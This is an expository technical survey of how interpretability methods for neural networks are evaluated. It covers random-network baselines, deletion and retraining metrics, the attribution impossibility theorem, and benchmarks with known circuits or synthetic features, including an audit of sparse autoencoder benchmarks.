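BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, even though its probes did not beat those trained on random networks. The probes used averaged activations from 1,000 sentences, and the words alone may account for most of the achievable accuracy on such data. The trained network might do better than the random ones on sentences in which "not" or sarcasm reverses the meaning. A failure to beat random networks, like a probe's failure, depends on the data and the statistic.

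### Why beating a random network is a low bar

Running the method on random networks shows how much the statistic varies among them, which addresses part of the estimation error. A researcher who tests every layer still has to correct for the number of tests. The comparison also reveals a common mismatch, in which a result attributed to training reflects information that was already in the network's input. It does not address misspecification, because an explanation can fit a trained network badly and still fit random ones worse.

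A probe that tracks a learned confound can also pass this test. Suppose a "truth" probe actually tracks how often similar statements appeared in the training data. A network with random weights has no record of that data, so the probe might score higher on the trained network than on every random copy. This result would correctly show that the probe had found something the network learned, but not that it had found truth.

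Comparison with random networks also doesn't solve non-identifiability, where several explanations fit the same behavior equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network in which two internal units copy a binary input, $A=X$ and $B=X$, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher tests whether a circuit explains the output by setting every unit outside it to 0. The circuit with only $A$ reproduces the output perfectly, and so do the circuit with only $B$ and the one with both. All three would easily outperform random networks that cannot compute $X$, and comparing them with more random networks would not help to choose between them.

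An intervention would distinguish these circuits. If the researcher sets $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input is, but the circuit with only $B$ wrongly predicts 0 when the input is 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. It is obvious which units to change in this network, but finding the right interventions is an open problem in large networks, where backup pathways may operate only in certain contexts.

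## Removing the features an attribution score ranks highest

Researchers usually test the accuracy of attribution scores by deleting the input features with the highest scores and measuring how far the model's output falls. This is meant to show whether the model relied on those features. Repeating an attribution can only show whether it is stable, and randomising the weights can only show whether it depends on the model.

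1. Score every feature of an input $x$ for the class $t$ that the model predicts.
2. Replace the $k$ highest-scoring features with a reference value, such as grey pixels, to get $x^{(k)}$.
3. Record $f_t(x^{(k)})$, the probability that the model now gives to class $t$.
4. Repeat for larger values of $k$.

Plotting the recorded probabilities gives the deletion curve. For an input with $N$ features, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, summarise it as

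$$\text{deletion}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}f_t\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr).$$

A low value is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion score uses the same average but starts from a blank input and adds features back in rank order, so a high value is good.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defined two related measures. If $r$ is the set of top-ranked words and $m$ is the probability of the predicted class, then

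$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highest-ranked words are removed, so it should be high if the model relies on those words. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. Despite its name, it should be low, because the model should be about as confident with those words alone as with the whole text.

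The size of the drop depends on the model, so DeYoung and colleagues also report the result for random scores. On film reviews, averaged over several removal levels, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words. Attention weights, which a model uses to combine information from different words, agreed better than LIME with the words people marked as evidence, but deleting the words with the highest attention weights lowered the probability by only 0.129. An explanation can therefore look more reasonable to people but be less faithful by this measure.

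### What "importance" can mean

Suppose a model has two binary inputs and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Both inputs are 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0. Removing either input alone changes nothing, while removing both changes the output from 1 to 0. With $v(A)$ as the output when only the inputs in $A$ are present, the Shapley value of the first input is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12,$$

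and the second input gets the same.

Computing a gradient requires a smooth version of the model, such as $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$. Its slope in $x_1$ is $1-x_2$, which is 0 when both inputs are 1. Integrated gradients average that slope along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, which again gives ½.

| Question about one input | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much does the output fall if only this input is removed? | 0 |
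| How much does the output rise if only this input is added to the baseline? | 1 |
| What is its Shapley share of the total change? | ½ |
| How fast does the output change if this input moves slightly? | 0 |

All four answers are correct, and people call each of them the input's importance. They make mistakes when they confuse one answer with another, for instance by taking the ½ to mean that removing the input would halve the output.

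*Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that an analyst can average over a distribution of values for an absent feature instead of giving it a fixed value. If each absent input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output with both inputs absent is ¾, and each Shapley value falls from ½ to ⅛.

Now add a third input, $x_3$, that the model ignores. The deletion and insertion scores react to different mistakes in the ranking:

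| Ranking | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1/3 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 2/3 | 1 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Insertion does not penalise a ranking that puts the ignored input second, because $x_1$ alone gives the full output. Deletion does penalise that ranking, but it adds no further penalty if the ignored input moves from second place to first. Two metrics can therefore score the same attribution method differently even when both work as designed.

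### Retraining on damaged inputs

A model may fail on a photo with most of its pixels greyed out because the photo is unlike anything in its training data, regardless of which pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using a classifier that correctly labelled 76.68% of intact ImageNet photos. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained on photos damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still in the photos.

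Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They delete the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the attribution method. They checked this on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put those 4 last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until the other 12 features were gone.

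On three photo datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did far better. Both compute attributions on 15 noisy copies of the image. VarGrad takes the variance of those attributions, and SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares.

However, ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, while the attribution describes the original one. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's watermark and ignores the animal. A correct attribution ranks the watermark first. Once the watermark is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the horse, so accuracy hardly falls and ROAR gives the correct attribution a poor score.

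Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the change of model and the redundancy of features. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may contain the same information. They therefore test several removal levels and look for a sudden drop once a whole redundant set is gone.

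Redundancy also limits what any ranking can do. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. A ranking is faithful if it reflects which feature each model relies on more, stable if it is the same for all the models, and complete if it places one feature above the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be all three. Declaring a tie gives up completeness.

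### Masks that reveal the class

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the deleted region. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method picks out the object, so deletion leaves a grey patch on the same side. The retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good method gets a bad score.

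They then trained a network on only the masks, the black-and-white maps of which pixels to delete. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after deletion. The information about the class that the retrained network can use is

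$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third cancels the second if the mask is hard to recover from the image. When the deleted pixels are all the same grey, anyone can recover the mask from $x'$, so the third term is zero and the leak is largest.

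Rong and colleagues therefore fill each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for the four adjacent pixels and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, and add a little noise. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by deleting the most relevant pixels first and once by deleting the least relevant first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when they filled deleted pixels with uniform grey and 0.61 when they used the new filling.

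The filled images also look more natural, so retraining made little difference. Rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD, "remove and debias". ROAD tests the original model, so the objection about the watermark no longer applies, and it takes less than 1% of the time needed with retraining.

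Better agreement between the removal orders does not establish that either measures faithfulness, since they could share a bias. We also shouldn't expect them to always agree. Rong and colleagues note that a method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels, and in the example with three inputs, deletion and insertion were affected by different mistakes.

### Deleting the same amount

Some tests for language models delete words at random, with probabilities that depend on the words' attribution scores. To test sufficiency, the experimenter keeps word $i$ with probability $s_i$, its score on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise replaces its vector with zeros. To test comprehensiveness, the experimenter removes the word with probability $s_i$. A method with higher average scores therefore leaves more of the text in the sufficiency test and less in the comprehensiveness test.

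Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this version of the test can reward meaningless scores. On film reviews, the test kept an average of 80 words when the scores were random and about 20 when they came from four gradient-based methods. Sufficiency, where higher is meant to be better, was 0.132 for the random scores and below 0.09 for the four methods.

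Their correction raises each score to a power $\alpha$, which they choose so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi.$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 of three words on average. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the scores become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so their order stays the same but the average rises to 1.6 words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results by the area under the curve.

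After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models in the main comparison, but on comprehensiveness they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan's own method, introduced in the same paper, had the best comprehensiveness. They acknowledge that texts with zeroed word vectors may still differ from natural ones.

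### Better scores without better explanations

If a metric measures faithfulness, changes that cannot make an explanation more faithful should not improve the explanation's score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tested ROAR and ROAD this way by blurring attribution maps with a standard filter. The filter had no access to the image or the model, so it could not add information about the model. Blurring still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78.

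They also give a case in which an uninformative map scores better than a faithful one. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its label is the colour of the first pixel. Half of the models rely on the first pixel and half on the second. A faithful map ranks the pixel the model relies on highest, so for half of the models ROAR deletes the second pixel, and a retrained network can still predict the label from the first. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest contains no information about the model, yet it reduces the retrained network to chance accuracy, which is the best possible ROAR score.

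In photos, blurred maps have an advantage because they delete connected regions, which a network cannot fill in from neighbouring pixels. Networks retrained on a dataset of bird photos reached 71% accuracy when the photos lost half of their pixels at random, but only 28% when they lost a random rectangle of the same area. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels, so the shape of the removed area may explain part of the two methods' success. Song, Cha and Seo recommend reporting how blurry a method's maps are alongside its ROAR score.

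A model's developer can also exploit the unnatural inputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a wrapper that detects whether words have been deleted from a text and changes the model's output only if they have. On a task about the results of clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of random attribution scores from 0.05 to 0.65, compared with 0.16 for LIME without the wrapper. The model's performance on whole texts stayed the same. Comprehensiveness depends on the model's behaviour on texts with deleted words, and in this case that behaviour can't be used to infer how the model handles whole texts.

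Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce attribution maps with good deletion and insertion scores. This is reasonable if those scores define what the user wants, but it makes a good score weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the network may have learned to exploit quirks of the test. They make the network rank whole regions during training, partly to discourage shortcuts that depend on individual pixels.

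### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-one said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They mostly cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, because scores mean different things in different methods.

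Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, news articles and photos. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. On photos, scores from LIME and a Shapley method had a correlation of 0.90 for large patches, while scores from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 for individual pixels.

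On data about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures how the output responds to small changes in a feature. The second also takes the feature's value into account, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

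In a follow-up survey, practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. An evaluation metric may not settle the conflict, because the ranking of methods can change with the metric's settings, as it did with the order of deletion. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes a benchmark called Meta-Rank that reduces the dependence on any one setting by assessing methods across many.

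### The impossibility theorem

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large family of attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions without further assumptions.

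The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A *complete* method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X).$$

A method is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods, meet both conditions.

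The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that behave near the input in any way the user wants to test and follow a simple piecewise linear function further away. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this. The baseline must also have some values outside the region near the input, as a black image usually does.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. The user's rule takes the attribution scores and reports "rising" or "falling", perhaps with some randomness. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all falling models, that the rule reports "falling", and let specificity be the lowest probability, over all rising models, that it reports "rising". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

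$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves ½ for both, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same limit applies to any other pair of local behaviours, such as "changes" and "stays constant".

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but receive the same score. With a single feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, compare

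$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}3x & \text{if } x\le 0.5\\ 2-x & \text{if } x>0.5.\end{cases}$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces every method in the family to give the feature a score of 1 for both. But increasing the feature from 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$, and nobody can tell from the score which model produced it. With more features, the proof uses models that depend only on the feature in question, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case. Raising or lowering the function near the baseline can give any local behaviour any score, including zero.

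SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem's proof uses those properties to show that their scores can be misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so the scores might still work well on the models that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether changing it would affect the output at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test was demanding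 because each feature was a single pixel.

### Asking the model directly

The theorem does not rule out methods that answer a narrower question. The gradient is enough to tell whether a sufficiently small change to a feature affects the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule based on the gradient can reach a specificity and sensitivity of 1 on this question, while complete and linear methods can still do no better than guessing. Those methods do worse because their scores also depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the input.

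For larger changes, the user can change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random trials, Bilodeau and colleagues give a test with a specificity of 1 and

$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

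The limit $L$ rules out effects confined to a tiny range of inputs, which random trials would probably miss. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, each trial has a 40% chance of finding the effect, and five trials have about a 92% chance.

The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching a sensitivity above 90% for a ten-pixel watermark, under the same limits, takes roughly 20,000 runs of the model.

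## Testing instruments on models whose answer is known

Deletion tests and random networks can expose a bad attribution score, but neither supplies the correct score to compare it with. To get one, researchers build cases in which they know the answer before they apply the instrument. The three main ways of doing this give them different kinds of knowledge.

| What researchers construct | What they know | What they don't know |
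|---|---|---|
| Data with a planted rule, such as a watermark on every positive image | Which parts of the input predict the label | Whether a model trained on the data uses those parts |
| A network with weights set by hand, or trained to follow a chosen algorithm | Which components carry out each step | How closely it resembles a network that learned freely |
| Artificial activations, made by adding up chosen feature directions | Each feature's direction and when it fires | How a model would use the features, since there is no model |

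### Planting a rule in the data

A model trained on data with a planted rule may not follow the rule. If every X-ray from a cancer centre carries a watermark, a classifier could learn to look for the watermark, for signs of cancer, or for both. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) identifies this fault in an earlier dataset of pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label. The dataset's creators treated the background as the only correct explanation. But a model trained on these pictures could also classify the animals accurately without their backgrounds, so an attribution map that highlighted the animal might have been right.

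Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to spoil the other clues. They keep each image's label with probability $r$, flip it otherwise, and then add the watermark according to the new label. A classifier that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most

$$\max(r,\,1-r),$$

so a classifier that does clearly better must be using it. With $r=0.5$ the limit is 50%, and the chance that such a classifier gets at least 95% of 200 test images right is below $10^{-43}$.

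The correct region also has to include places where a mark is missing. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a model can classify them all by checking only the top. For a model that does this, a map that highlights the empty top edge of a negative image is correct.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate similar bird species after randomising the labels and altering the images of one class, for example with a watermark, a blur or a shift in hue. Seventy exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all of their attribution should have fallen inside the altered region, but none of the five methods tested consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would place 40%. The methods also tended to detect a watermark's presence better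 than its absence.

When $r$ is above 0.5, the original image is also informative, and the correct answer becomes a range. For a near-perfect classifier, the planted mark's Shapley share of the accuracy is at least $1.5-r$. At $r=0.8$, any share from 70% to 100% is consistent with the data.

In a test on beer reviews, the researchers assigned random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The trained model was over 97% accurate, but it gave the articles only 8.6% of its attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Attention weights are therefore a poor guide to which words matter. They may still accurately record which positions the model draws on, because this model runs the text through a recurrent layer before it applies attention, so the activation at a neighbouring word can already contain information about the article.

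Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers try a method on a model guaranteed to use a known feature before using the method to interpret a real model.

### Networks with weights set by hand

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses small networks whose weights were set by hand, so what each network computes is known. Each has one kind of behaviour that might mislead an attribution method. In one network, a second feature can cancel the first feature's usual effect on the output, as when a normal temperature is no longer reassuring because the patient has taken a drug that lowers fever. The table shows the mean squared error of each method's scores, where 0 is perfect.

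| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 3.287 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

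KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model. Direct sampling estimates the same values with much smaller error, so KernelSHAP's poor results probably come from its estimation method and not from Shapley values themselves.

Knowing every weight does not settle what the correct score is. Suppose a network outputs 1 when feature $x$ is present alone and 0 when the cancelling feature $c$ is present too. With both present, Lee and colleagues remove $c$ first and then $x$:

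$$\phi_c=f(x,c)-f(x)=0-1=-1,\qquad \phi_x=f(x)-f(\varnothing)=1-0=1.$$

Removing $x$ first would give both features a score of 0, and Shapley values average the two orders to give $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The gradient-based methods also give both features 0 when the features cancel, because the hidden units that carry them are switched off. The gradient-based methods' error of 0.175 therefore depends largely on the removal order Lee and colleagues chose.

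Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. Most methods did worse on these, as expected if the networks had not learned the rules exactly. On cancelling features, however, the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 on the handcrafted network to 0.060 on the trained one, while the error of sampled Shapley values rose from 0.055 to 0.068, so sampling lost its advantage. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish.

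The handcrafted networks are better suited to finding mistakes in software. In one of them, certain inputs raise the score of every class equally and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these inputs an attribution of zero, but the version in Captum, a popular library, had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong case, and correcting it reduced the error to 0.000.

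The benchmark's image tasks have no handcrafted networks, only shapes pasted onto backgrounds unrelated to the label. With a convolutional network, about 95% of the attribution fell on the shape, but with a vision transformer only about 70% did. The methods may work less well on transformers, or the transformer may have been using the background. Knowing the planted rule isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

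### Computing the correct score from the trained model

A researcher can also let a model learn whatever it likes and then measure what it uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate the truth about the data, meaning the features that determine the label, from the truth about the model, meaning the features that affect its output. They define the importance of a component $S_j$ as

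$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j),$$

where $x\setminus S_j$ is the input after an intervention on that component. This remains well defined for an inaccurate model. To avoid the unnatural inputs that trouble deletion tests, they use artificial data in which the altered inputs are also normal. Their bird pictures, for example, consist of separate parts such as wings and a beak, and the training set includes birds with parts missing.

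To compare an attribution with these importances, they scale both to sum to 1 and add up the smaller of the two values for each component, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Method | Table with three features | Bird silhouettes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | 0.378 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 | 0.380 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | 0.380 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 | 0.342 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 0.293 |

The gradient's near-perfect score on the table is less impressive than it looks. There, the intervention lowers a feature by one of 100 steps, so

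$$g_j\approx\frac{1}{100}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},$$

and the correct answer is almost the gradient itself. For the silhouettes, the intervention removes a whole body part, and the gradient does no better than the other methods. On a third kind of data, sequences that trace each bird's outline, the best method was RISE (0.522), which hides random sections of the input and records how the output changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. Part of the reason is that their tests ask about interventions of different sizes.

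Known answers can also test the metrics that researchers use when they have no ground truth. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) pasted geometric shapes onto crowded pictures from *Where's Waldo?*, using the same range of backgrounds for every shape. They then checked whether the attribution maps that matched the shapes best also scored best on each metric. The widely used Average Drop, which measures how far the model's confidence falls when only the highlighted areas remain, agreed least with the ground truth. It gives a perfect score to a map that highlights the entire image, since nothing is hidden. ROAD, the deletion test that fills in missing pixels from their neighbours, did much better, as did a new metric that Domeniconi and colleagues built from it.

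The models were about 99% accurate and the backgrounds contained no clue, so the models must have been using the shapes. But a network could recognise a triangle from one corner, and a map that correctly highlighted only that corner would then get a lower score on the test.

### Compiled and constrained networks

To test methods that search for circuits, researchers need models whose internal computation they already know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short readable program into the weights of a transformer, so every component has a known function. Unlike trained networks, compiled ones have mostly zero weights and activations, and no two features share a direction. A circuit-finding method might work on them only because of this simpler structure.

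In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train more natural networks to follow a known program. They assign each step of the program to a component, such as an attention head. During training, they patch a step in the program and the matching activation in the network, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.

Components outside the intended circuit can still contribute to the output, because this training never intervenes on them. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap activations in those components and penalise any change in the output. They train the 16 main networks until they pass both checks on every validation example.

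The correct circuit is known only for interventions that swap activations between inputs. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead, components outside the circuit also changed the output. A component can contribute the same amount on every input, and zeroing removes that contribution while swapping preserves it. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

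They compared five circuit-finding methods by how well each separated connections inside the known circuit from those outside. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them and keeps those whose removal matters, was clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can mask ($p\approx0.0004$). Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had worked out by hand found little difference between the two. ACDC did not differ significantly from a gradient method that averages along a path, though this does not prove that they are equally good.

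Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst-case test, on the grounds that a method that cannot find the circuit in such small networks will not give faithful results in large language models. Their own results give a reason to doubt this. Two of the gradient-based methods did poorly, which may be because gradients in these networks were very small, possibly from the long training to perfect scores. If so, those methods failed because of how the researchers made the networks, and they might do better on others.

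### Known circuits and faithful circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, test circuit-finding methods on a network of this constrained kind and on four ordinary language models. For the language models, whose true circuits are unknown, they measure faithfulness:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the preference for the correct answer, $N$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with every component replaced. A circuit that behaves like the full model has $f=1$. Mueller and colleagues average the distance $|1-f|$ over circuits ranging from 0.1% of the model to all of it, so that a method isn't judged by a single circuit size.

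The table shows results for variants of one gradient-based method, from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The language models perform the task about Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues studied.

| Variant | Known circuit, AUROC (high is good) | GPT-2, distance (low is good) | Qwen2.5, distance (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
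| Replaces activations with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Replaces them with values from an altered input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Same, averaging gradients between the two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Same, averaging gradients between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The variant that uses averages is second best at finding the known circuit, but its circuits on GPT-2 are by far the least faithful. This is partly because the benchmark tests faithfulness by inserting values from altered inputs, which favours variants that do the same. The known-circuit scores also come from a single small network. Still, the two measures need not agree. Méloux and colleagues found two circuits in one Llama model that shared almost no connections but reproduced its answers equally well.

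The newest methods in the comparison have results only for faithfulness. One team changed how it selected connections, including by resampling the data and discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples. Its distance was 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama, where the best older method had a distance of 0.09. Another team combined four sets of scores and got the highest value, 2.43, on a measure that averages $f$. Since $f=1$ means a circuit matches the model, an average of 2.43 means the preference for the correct answer is much stronger in these circuits than in GPT-2. Arad and colleagues call the gains notable, and they are gains on the stated measures, but nobody has yet shown that the new methods are better at recovering a circuit known to be there.

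### An audit of SAE benchmarks

Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data showed that SAEs can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the underlying features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, asked whether the scores people use to compare SAEs would notice. The audit, from May 2026, covers six evaluations in SAEBench, the standard suite, and three of them can run on synthetic data:

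- *Sparse probing* works as in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, except that the probe can use several latents to predict a concept.
- *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR) trains a probe for one property, such as profession, on data where it always coincides with another, such as gender. It then removes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.
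- *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) trains probes for four related classes, such as professions. It removes the $N$ latents that matter most to one probe, and the score is the damage to that probe minus the average damage to the others.

To measure reliability, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. SCR with 500 latents removed had a mean of 0.351 and a standard deviation of 0.022, or about 6% of the mean. From five runs, the smallest difference between two single scores that is significant at the 5% level is

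$$t_{0.025,\,4}\times\sqrt2\times s\approx3.93\,s,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation. That is about 0.09 for this version of SCR, and 0.012 for sparse probing with five latents. For TPP at its standard setting of ten latents, the standard deviation was 39% of the mean, partly because the mean was close to zero.

Even a score with a small percentage of noise may fail to distinguish SAEs, because the SAEs may differ by even less. Chanin trained four versions of one SAE design from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between versions that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven were plain measures of reconstruction. On SCR and TPP at their standard settings, a different version scored best for each of the three seeds.

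Chanin also followed four very different SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. For all four, SCR and TPP scores with 50 or more latents removed fell as training went on. At SCR's standard setting of ten latents, the SCR score still fell for two of them. A user could conclude from these scores that training makes an SAE worse, which Chanin regards as a clear fault in the metrics. The decline alone doesn't prove the metrics are faulty, because training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, which might make some concepts harder to isolate. Settling the question requires SAEs whose quality is known.

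### Scores compared with known features

For that, the audit uses SynthSAEBench, which generates each activation as

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384}c_i\,d_i+b.$$

The directions $d_i$ are random, and most of the strengths $c_i$ are zero at any one time. The features are designed to imitate language. Some are far more common than others, and about two thirds belong to trees in which a feature can fire only if its parent does. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data. Each had 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumes they learned roughly the 4,096 most common features.

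Two scores measure an SAE's true quality here. One pairs latents with true features and averages the cosines between their directions, much as Song and colleagues compared two SAEs. The other is an F1 score, which is high if latents fire when their features do and not otherwise. The table shows the variation on reseeding for the Gemma SAE beside the rank correlations with true quality across the 35 synthetic SAEs. The sparse probing row is for detecting single features that the SAEs should have learned.

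| Score | Variation on reseeding (%) | Correlation with true directions | Correlation with true firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 1.2 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 4.4 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 6.2 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 39 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 2.8 | +0.60 | −0.49 |

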